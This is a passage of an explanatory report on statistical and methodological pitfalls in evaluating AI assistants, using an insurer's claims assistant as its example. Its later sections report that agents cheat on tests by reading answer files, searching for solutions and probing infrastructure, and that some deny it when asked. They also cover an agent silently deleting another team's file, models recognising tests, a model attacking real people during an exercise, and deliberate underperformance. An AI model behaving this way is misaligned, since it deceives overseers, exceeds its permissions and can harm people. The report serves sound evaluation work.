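| 387 of 400 | 96.75% | 94.9% | Not met |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 92.7% | Not met |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 94.9% | Not met |

The same 97% passes on 400 claims and fails on 100, and even a perfect score on 50 claims is too little evidence.

The more familiar Wald interval gets its lower bound by subtracting z standard errors from the score. For 50 of 50 that bound is 100%, although 50 correct claims can't prove that the assistant never makes mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that such intervals fail badly on small tests, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. The Wald interval did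 so consistently less than 95% of the time. The Wilson interval was usually within 2.5 points of 95%, although it fell to 89% with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, almost always reached 95% but was slightly wider. Its lower bound for 388 of 400 is about 95.2%, so R1 passes with either the Wilson or the Clopper-Pearson interval.

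The test can also fail a good assistant. With 400 urgent claims, R1 allows 12 misses. An assistant that finds 97% of urgent claims in the long run will miss 12 on average, so it has about a 58% chance of passing. One that finds 98% has a 94% chance. To give the 97% assistant a 90% chance, the insurer would need about 830 urgent claims. If one claim in twenty is urgent, the handlers would have to review about 16,600 claims to find them. The managers should see this figure before they agree to R1, because the alternatives to reviewing that many claims are a lower target, less confidence or a better assistant.

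### Claims that arrive together

The formula assumes that each claim is a separate piece of evidence, which is often untrue. After a water main bursts, five neighbours may describe the same brown water in similar words, and an assistant that misjudges one of their claims will probably misjudge the others.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If the 400 claims come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, and the claims carry as much information as about 222 independent claims. The lower bound drops to about 94.5%, and R1 fails with the same 388 correct answers.

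The insurer would need 720 claims in such groups to regain the original precision. It would usually do better to sample one claim from each incident. Otherwise, it could estimate the correlation from the engineers' practice claims before the final run, because anyone who estimates it afterwards will know which value produces a pass.

### Comparing two assistants

The insurer also uses the test to choose between versions. If the current assistant scores 94% and a candidate scores 96% on the same claims, the candidate may be better, or the difference may be due to chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing systems item by item and reporting an interval for the difference, because both systems face the same easy and hard items and much of the noise cancels out.

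On 400 urgent claims, the current assistant misses 24 and the candidate misses 16. If the current assistant also misses all 16 of the claims the candidate misses, the two differ on eight claims, and the candidate is right on all eight. Two equally good assistants would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If the two assistants miss entirely different claims, they differ on 40, with the candidate right on 24 and wrong on 16. Two equally good assistants would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. The gap is two percentage points in both cases, so the insurer can't judge it from the two scores alone and needs the stored answers.

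### Showing that a failure is rare

R2 allows the assistant to disclose another claimant's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. If the assistant's true rate were exactly that, the chance of n clean conversations would be 0.999ⁿ. The insurer can claim 95% confidence that R2 is met once this chance falls to 5%, which takes 2,995 clean conversations (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). Dividing 3 by the permitted rate gives approximately the same number. With only 300 clean conversations, the insurer could claim only that the rate is at most about 1 in 100.

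Under the Wilson formula, about 2,700 clean conversations would be enough, which is slightly too lenient, so the exact calculation is the better choice for rare events. A plan that allows one disclosure needs about 4,740 conversations. The insurer has to choose between these plans before testing starts. If it planned for 2,995, found one disclosure and then continued to 4,740, it would have given the assistant two chances to pass.

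An assistant that barely satisfies R2 will almost certainly fail this test. One that leaks in 1 conversation in 5,000, a fifth of the rate R2 allows, has a 55% chance of completing 2,995 conversations without a leak. At 1 in 50,000, the chance is 94%.

The conversations also have to be independent. Running 300 claims ten times each produces 3,000 conversations but only 300 different situations, which may not include the one that leads the system to confuse two customers called Smith. A larger sample also does not correct for disclosures that the grader misses. Similarly, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items does not reduce one part of the error in model judges' scores.

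### Average success and consistency

An assistant with a 97% chance of success on every claim will succeed on a given claim in all five independent runs only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859). If it instead fails on the same 3% of claims in every run, it will succeed in all five runs on 97% of claims. Both assistants have the same average, but only the second one's failures are predictable enough for the insurer to plan around.

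A single run can give a misleading score even on a large test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that evaluators need about 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain.

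Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at consistency as one part of reliability. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same.
- Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The alterations are tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
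- Predictability covers how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are.

One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. A task that an agent solves five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that it never solves. Four successes out of five score 0.36. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, so a buyer has to read the two together, because an assistant that missed every urgent claim would be perfectly consistent.

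One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on every task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from the airline part of τ-bench. The study left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Over those two years accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on a repeat of a task they had already solved. They chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

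Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions still made many of them perform worse. In recent models, stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing successes from failures. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on an average. The insurer has a similar reason to keep R2 separate from R1, since sorting more claims correctly doesn't make up for leaking an address.

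The study covers only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks, and uses one harness for each. It also relies on a language model to judge safety breaches. Its newest models predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the trend may have changed, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on the trend. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of a test protocol instead of an optional setting.

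Running the 400 claims five times would help the insurer mainly by showing which claims the assistant misses every time and which it misses only sometimes. R1 concerns the average, because in use the assistant sorts each claim once.

### Rules that turn results into verdicts

A lower bound below the required 95% can mean that the assistant is too weak or that the test was too small. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that separates these cases for systems that advise on high-stakes decisions, mainly in healthcare. A result passes if its whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies on the other side. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is inconclusive and the evaluators need more cases.

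One measure is the largest share of patients whose classification changes when a hospital adjusts the score at which the system raises an alert. The limit is 10%. On one American health survey, the interval ran from 7.8% to 11.6%, which includes the limit, so the result was inconclusive. On another, it ran from 63.2% to 65.2%, so the system clearly failed.

The insurer can apply the same rule to R1 with two-sided Wilson intervals. If the assistant found 368 of 400 urgent claims, the interval would run from 88.9% to 94.3%, and the engineers would have to improve the assistant. If it found 97 of 100, the interval would run from 91.5% to 99.0%, and the sensible next step would be a larger test. The assistant would not have met R1 in either case, but the insurer should record which kind of failure it was.

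Under this rule, 388 of 400 is also inconclusive, because its interval starts at 94.8%. The two-sided 95% interval is stricter than R1's one-sided bound because it leaves a 2.5% risk at each end, while R1's bound leaves 5% at the lower end. Both choices are valid, but they lead to different verdicts on the same data.

RISED also corrects for running eight tests at once, since each test adds a chance of a false alarm. The insurer has a similar problem, because an assistant with a 90% chance of meeting each of three requirements will meet all three only about 73% of the time, if the results are independent. The extra tests don't help an unfit assistant, because it still has to pass the one it is unfit for.

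Bellibatlu and colleagues tried RISED on models that predict from tables of data, so its use for language models is untested. They took the default thresholds from published conventions and advise users to recalibrate them. They acknowledge that on one hospital dataset they treated repeat visits by the same patient as separate cases, which makes the intervals too narrow, just as grouped claims do.

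In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge an AI agent together with the people who check its answers. Under their framework, READY, evaluators use practice cases to choose a rule for which answers go to a person. They then freeze the rule and test it on new cases. The combination of agent and reviewer qualifies only if the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate reaches the target. Repeated runs of a case count as one case, and evaluators must keep related cases, such as those of one patient, together in the analysis.

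Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agents that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. They used 375 cases to choose the rules and another 375 to test them, with a target success rate of 76%. Agents sent a case to a human reviewer when their stated confidence was low. GLM-5.2 and its reviewers had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, but they didn't qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

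These results assume that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. No reviewer took part, and the lower bound doesn't account for uncertainty about the 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, so its estimate and lower bound were both exactly 90%. Chatrath and colleagues partly address this by reporting how accurate the reviewers would need to be for each agent to qualify. Sonnet 5 would qualify with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89.0%, only one percentage point below the assumed accuracy.

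### Fixing the pass mark before the run

Chatrath and colleagues also measured how often rules chosen to just meet a target on practice cases qualify on new ones. A rule that just reaches 76% in practice may have done so partly by luck, and to qualify, its lower bound on new cases has to clear the target. Across a range of targets, only 46% of such rules qualified, compared with 95% of rules that beat the target by five points in practice. The insurer's engineers should likewise aim well above 95% on their practice claims.

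When the insurer preregisters the test, it should settle the number of claims, the formula for the lower bound, the confidence level, the allowance for grouped claims and which run to report, as well as the target. Suppose the assistant finds 387 of 400 urgent claims. The Wald formula gives a lower bound of 95.3% and the Wilson formula 94.9%, so anyone who picks the formula after seeing the result can choose whether the assistant passes. The same is true of the confidence level, the allowance for grouped claims and the choice of run.

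The plan should also cover a second attempt. The insurer would need new claims for it, as under READY, but new claims alone don't prevent a lucky pass. An assistant whose true rate is just below 95% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, so two attempts raise the risk to almost 10%. An insurer that wants to allow two attempts can require 97.5% confidence in each, which keeps the total risk near 5%. The assistant then needs to find 389 of the 400 urgent claims instead of 388.

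## Experiments on what distorts test results

The lower bound for R1 allows for chance, but not for faults that shift the score of every run in the same direction. If the assistant's model had seen half of the test claims in training, a test of 4,000 claims would narrow the margin of error without correcting the score. Researchers measure such faults by changing one thing about a test, such as the age of the tasks or the number of attempts, and seeing how much the score changes.

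### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, usually raises a model's score because the model can recall answers it would otherwise have to work out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores, even if the model never saw the questions.

The usual experiment compares a public test with a fresh one of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, Scale AI, 2024) did this with GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems that matched the old ones in number of steps, size of answers and how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models did about equally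 well on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have a larger gap, but the relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorised problems probably explain only part of the gap.

Another approach is to ask a model for something it could hardly know without having seen the material. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam gave models the description of a software fault and asked which file contained it, without showing them the project. The best result was 76% correct on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The 53% shows that descriptions often reveal the file, or that models know many public projects well. The score on SWE-bench Verified is probably 23 points higher because models remember the benchmark, although its fault descriptions may also be more revealing.

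Fresh tasks may happen to be harder than old ones, which would produce the same kind of gap in scores as contamination. Suppose the supplier releases a new model, and the assistant now finds 392 of 400 urgent claims (98%) in a set that has been sent to the supplier's servers many times, but 380 of 400 (95%) among claims that no model has received. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. The insurer should have the clerks sort both sets too. If they also do three points worse on the new claims, those claims are probably harder. If they do equally well on both, contamination becomes the better explanation, and the insurer should use the 95% score.

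Keeping the tasks private prevents most contamination, but it doesn't help with a model that has already seen them. It also doesn't help much if an agent with internet access can look up a published solution during the test.

### Weak elicitation

A poor set-up lowers the score, sometimes by more than the difference between two generations of models. OpenAI almost tripled its model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by making two changes to the harness. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score varied more than threefold with reasoning effort.

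Repeated attempts can also reveal ability that a single attempt misses. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek coding model try each software repair problem in a public benchmark up to 250 times. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. If a model succeeds once in every 100 tries, the chance of at least one success in 250 independent tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

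The right figure, 15.9% or 56%, depends on who will use the model. An attacker looking for a software flaw can often check each attempt automatically and keep the one that works, so a single-attempt score would understate the danger. The insurer has no program that can pick the one good draft out of 250. Its handlers see one draft for each claim, so a score based on the best of many attempts would mislead its managers.

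Evaluators can look for weak elicitation by giving the system more reasoning, more attempts or better instructions until the score stops rising. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the system's capability. A plateau is better evidence, but it doesn't establish an upper bound, because someone may later find a better prompt or tool.

Counting refusals separately from wrong answers also helps. A model that refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 correctly scores 60% overall, but 75% on the questions it attempted. Neither figure shows how it would have done on the other 20. The Network asks evaluators who refine a set-up to record what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. Readers can then see whether the score rose because the changes made the task clearer to the model or because the evaluators tried 50 prompts and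 kept the one that happened to score highest.

### Cheating on the task or the grader

An agent cheats when it passes a test by breaking the rules or fooling the grader. This is often called reward hacking, because training rewards models for passing checks. How often agents cheat is a separate measure from how much cheating inflates their scores.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raised models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. It tested 22 models under three sets of instructions, and each of the 1,518 resulting records was audited individually. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. One model's score was about five times too high. Models searched the web for published solutions, read the answers from files in the test infrastructure and probed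 the environment for clues.

The 26.1% probably underestimates what a model can do without cheating, since a model that looked up a solution might have found it on its own. An evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again to find out.

Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for answers. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. Four models cheated more with added instructions, but the evidence for this is weak because each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, so chance differences in a few runs could explain the increase.

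Earlier audits found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Only the second figure is directly comparable with his 37.1%, because the NIST total includes failed runs. Different models and detection methods may explain some of the remaining difference.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counted attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or taking an action the rules explicitly prohibit, and it never prompted a model to cheat. A language model reviewed the full record of each run. The researchers checked its findings against cheating that people had found by hand, and they treat their rates as lower bounds because it may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK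 tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of about three points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. Most models also denied wrongdoing when the testers asked, so an agent's own account is a poor way to check whether it cheated.

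#### Gray Swan's comparison

The widest differences between models come from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in its test of cheating on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. These are some of the results:

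| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top of the table is uncertain. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

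Gray Swan calculates each figure as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario. A buyer could avoid the first agent's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but would have to watch the second agent on every task. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps to distinguish these cases.

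The company's definition also covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent could do that without raising its benchmark score. The tracker therefore measures how agents tend to behave, and a buyer can't subtract 62.8% from a model's score on another test to correct that score.

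Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. However, Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates it measures cannot be compared with AISI's because the models, tasks and definitions differ.

#### Detecting and preventing it

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks. The tasks were built so that agents could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. The detection methods were extra tests that the agent never saw, a check for edited files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. This leaves open how to detect cheating in unclear cases, where people may also disagree about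 what counts as cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of these disputes by planting shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can record when an agent takes one. It also tests whether prompts prevent exploits that their wording doesn't cover. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

Repairing the test is more dependable than telling agents not to cheat. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten agent benchmarks in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and found 219 flaws. On four of the benchmarks, repairs reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from almost 100% to under 10%. These percentages measure how many tasks an agent could exploit, not how often agents cheated in published runs. Because some tasks remained open to cheating, evaluators still have to read the run records after a repair.

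A similar fault could raise the claims assistant's test score without the assistant breaking any rule, because it is allowed to read the policy database. Removing later notes and bills from the test claims isn't enough if the test copy of the database still holds them. The engineers should log which records the assistant opens and check that none dates from after the claim arrived.

### Recognising a test

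A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. There is now good evidence that recent models often consider whether they are being tested, but much less evidence of how this affects their results.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports the figure. It doesn't measure how often the thought changed what the model did, and because it comes from one test, it can't serve as a rate for the model's ordinary work.

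Anthropic, the model's developer, looked for a closer link between test awareness and behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal workings reviewed each record of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

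Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is strong because a reader who knows that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of records still can't tell whether the model would behave better, worse or much the same in ordinary use. The figures also depend on how a judge interprets internal signals, which is harder to check than whether an answer is wrong.

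The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures are not directly comparable because the tests differ, and the 43% counts only cases in which awareness affected a choice. The four percentages that cheema compares are better evidence of an increase because they use the same scale.

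#### The effect on tests of behaviour

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves. Anthropic mentions this risk when discussing its own audits. It also warns that the audits' frequency estimates are only rough because the researchers deliberately searched for striking failures.

A model that believes nothing is real may also behave worse, taking risks it would otherwise avoid. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software that others would install. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked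 it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because such incidents had made it less certain.

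The insurer can measure the effect on its own assistant by changing only the details that reveal a letter is a test. Suppose its engineers prepare 500 customer letters in two versions, one with names such as "Test Customer 17" and suspiciously round sums, and one that looks like ordinary post. The assistant promises payment too early in 3 drafts for the first version and 15 for the second. If all 18 mistakes concern different letters, chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. The insurer should then use the 3% error rate from the realistic letters instead of the 0.6% rate from the artificial ones.

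After engineers remove the signs they notice, the model may still pick up others. To check, they can mix test letters with real ones and ask the model to sort them. If it is right about half the time, it probably can't tell them apart, at least when someone asks. The engineers should run this check on the model alone and with letters they don't need for the final test.

#### The effect on tests of capability

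None of these findings shows that a model scored below its ability. Students know when they are taking an exam, and usually try harder because of it. To show that a model underperformed on purpose, an evaluator needs evidence that the model could have done better and that its failure wasn't an ordinary mistake, a refusal or the result of a poor prompt.

Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests and that this is hard to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by AISI in which one team trained some models to do worse than they could, and a second team could not reliably tell them from honest models. Further training on the task restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

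The first team created the underperformance on purpose, so the exercise doesn't show how often it arises without such training. It does show that a low score on an ordinary run isn't enough to rule out a dangerous ability, particularly if the model was aware of the test. This error matters less to the insurer, because an assistant that held back on R1 would find too few urgent claims and fail. The insurer would lose a good product, but no customer would be put at risk.

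### What the results report should include

The report should give the result of each check beside the main score, and "not checked" for any check that wasn't done. The insurer shouldn't combine these errors into a single corrected score. Contamination may raise a score by three points and weak instructions may lower it by three, so the corrections would cancel out. But in use the assistant will handle unfamiliar claims with the same weak instructions, so it may do worse than the corrected score suggests.

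| Error | Likely effect | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Raises the score | Scores on old and fresh tasks, with the clerks' scores on both; which suppliers had received the tasks before |
| Weak elicitation | Lowers the score | Scores at each level of reasoning effort and number of attempts; refusals and empty answers; whether the score was still rising |
| Cheating | Raises the score | Pass rates with and without cheated passes; the definition used; how many planted cases the detector missed; any internet access |
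| Recognising a test | Can raise or lower the rate of bad behaviour; effect on capability scores uncertain | How often recognition occurred and how the evaluators identified it; results with and without obvious signs of a test |
| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers the score | Unexplained drops from earlier versions or related tests; any gain from further training, beside the gain of a comparison model |

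## Trials with people and observation of systems in use

Even if the claims assistant meets R1 to R3 and the checks for contamination and cheating find nothing wrong, the managers won't know how many urgent claims the department will deal with in time once its handlers use the assistant every day. External validity is how far a test result holds in real use. A large, carefully graded test can have low external validity if the cases, the people or the work around the system differ from those in real use.

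*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* directly measured the gap between radiologists' performance in a test and in ordinary screening. Radiologists read 758 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) that a screening programme had already assessed. Half showed cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had detected 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the test, they detected 81% but cleared only 67%. The images were the same, but cancer was nearly a hundred times as common in the test as in ordinary screening, so the readers had good reason to suspect cancer in any image.

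When the radiologists in the test had AI support, they detected 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. A hospital that relied on this test might have concluded that AI makes radiologists miss cancers. A much larger trial in real screening found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI, although the trial used the AI differently.

The clerks who provide the insurer's human baseline could react like the radiologists. If half the claims in their test are urgent, they will probably mark claims urgent more readily than they do in the ordinary post, where only one in twenty is. The insurer should test them with the usual proportion of urgent claims.

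### What randomisation adds

Choosing at random which handlers use the assistant tends to even out differences between the groups, including those that nobody thought to record. If their results then differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is probably the cause. Comparing volunteers with the other handlers is the simplest kind of trial, but volunteers may be quicker, younger or keener, and might have outperformed their colleagues anyway.

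*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read them and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

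The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to find in time and that doctors diagnosed between two rounds or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that AI would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. AI passed narrowly, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ends at 1.18 and the limit was 1.20. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70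 fewer to 0.28 more.

A test on stored images could not have measured this outcome, because it depended on what the radiologists did with the AI's advice and on the women's health over the following years. The insurer's equivalent would be the share of urgent claims that a handler deals with within an hour. Its managers could decide before the trial to accept the assistant if the data rule out a drop of more than two percentage points in that share.

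They would also have to choose whether to randomise claims or handlers. If they randomise claims, every handler works both with and without the assistant, and may learn from its drafts how to write better letters without it. The trial would then understate the assistant's effect. Randomising handlers reduces this problem but provides less information. With 20 handlers in each group and 200 claims per handler, the insurer would have 8,000 claims. If the correlation between claims with the same handler is 0.05, the formula for grouped claims makes these equivalent to about 730 independent claims.

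### Strong benchmark scores and little help in the laboratory

By 2025, language models had outperformed experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This raised the concern that they could teach beginners to make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models helped people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 153 participants worked without guidance on tasks that together simulate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used a model.

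Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage from the models, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Its planners had assumed completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and a separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

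Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the models. Participants with models did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

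Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Among the 128 who stayed, the gap in growing cells was larger, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. But people may have stayed because their work was going well, and the models could have influenced that, so leaving out the others partly undoes the randomisation. Similarly, if some of the insurer's handlers stop using the assistant after a week, the insurer should still count them in the assistant's group, because handlers will also stop using it after release.

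The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that beginners couldn't recognise wrong answers or didn't know what to ask, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms. A handler who doesn't know the policy wording may likewise gain less from a draft than the engineers expect.

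### Why trials soon concern old models

Most of the models in the laboratory trial, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, were outdated when the results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the eight-week trial, and the researchers let participants use them. Keeping only the original models would have made the treatment uniform but even less current. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and this warning applies even more now that models have improved so much.

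The Swedish trial took longer because interval cancers take time to appear. Its last participant joined in December 2022, and the main result came out in January 2026. Researchers can publish interim results on outcomes they can measure sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. That difference was just short of statistical significance, and it couldn't show whether the additional cancers would otherwise have appeared between screenings.

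The insurer can get results faster because a claim takes only weeks to settle. It could also keep a small comparison group permanently by randomly assigning one claim in twenty to the clerks. Each new version of the assistant could then be compared with current human work from its first day. With 20,000 claims a year, the clerks would sort about 1,000. That is enough to compare average handling times, but only about 50 would be urgent, too few to detect a small rise in missed emergencies.

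### Experts grading real work

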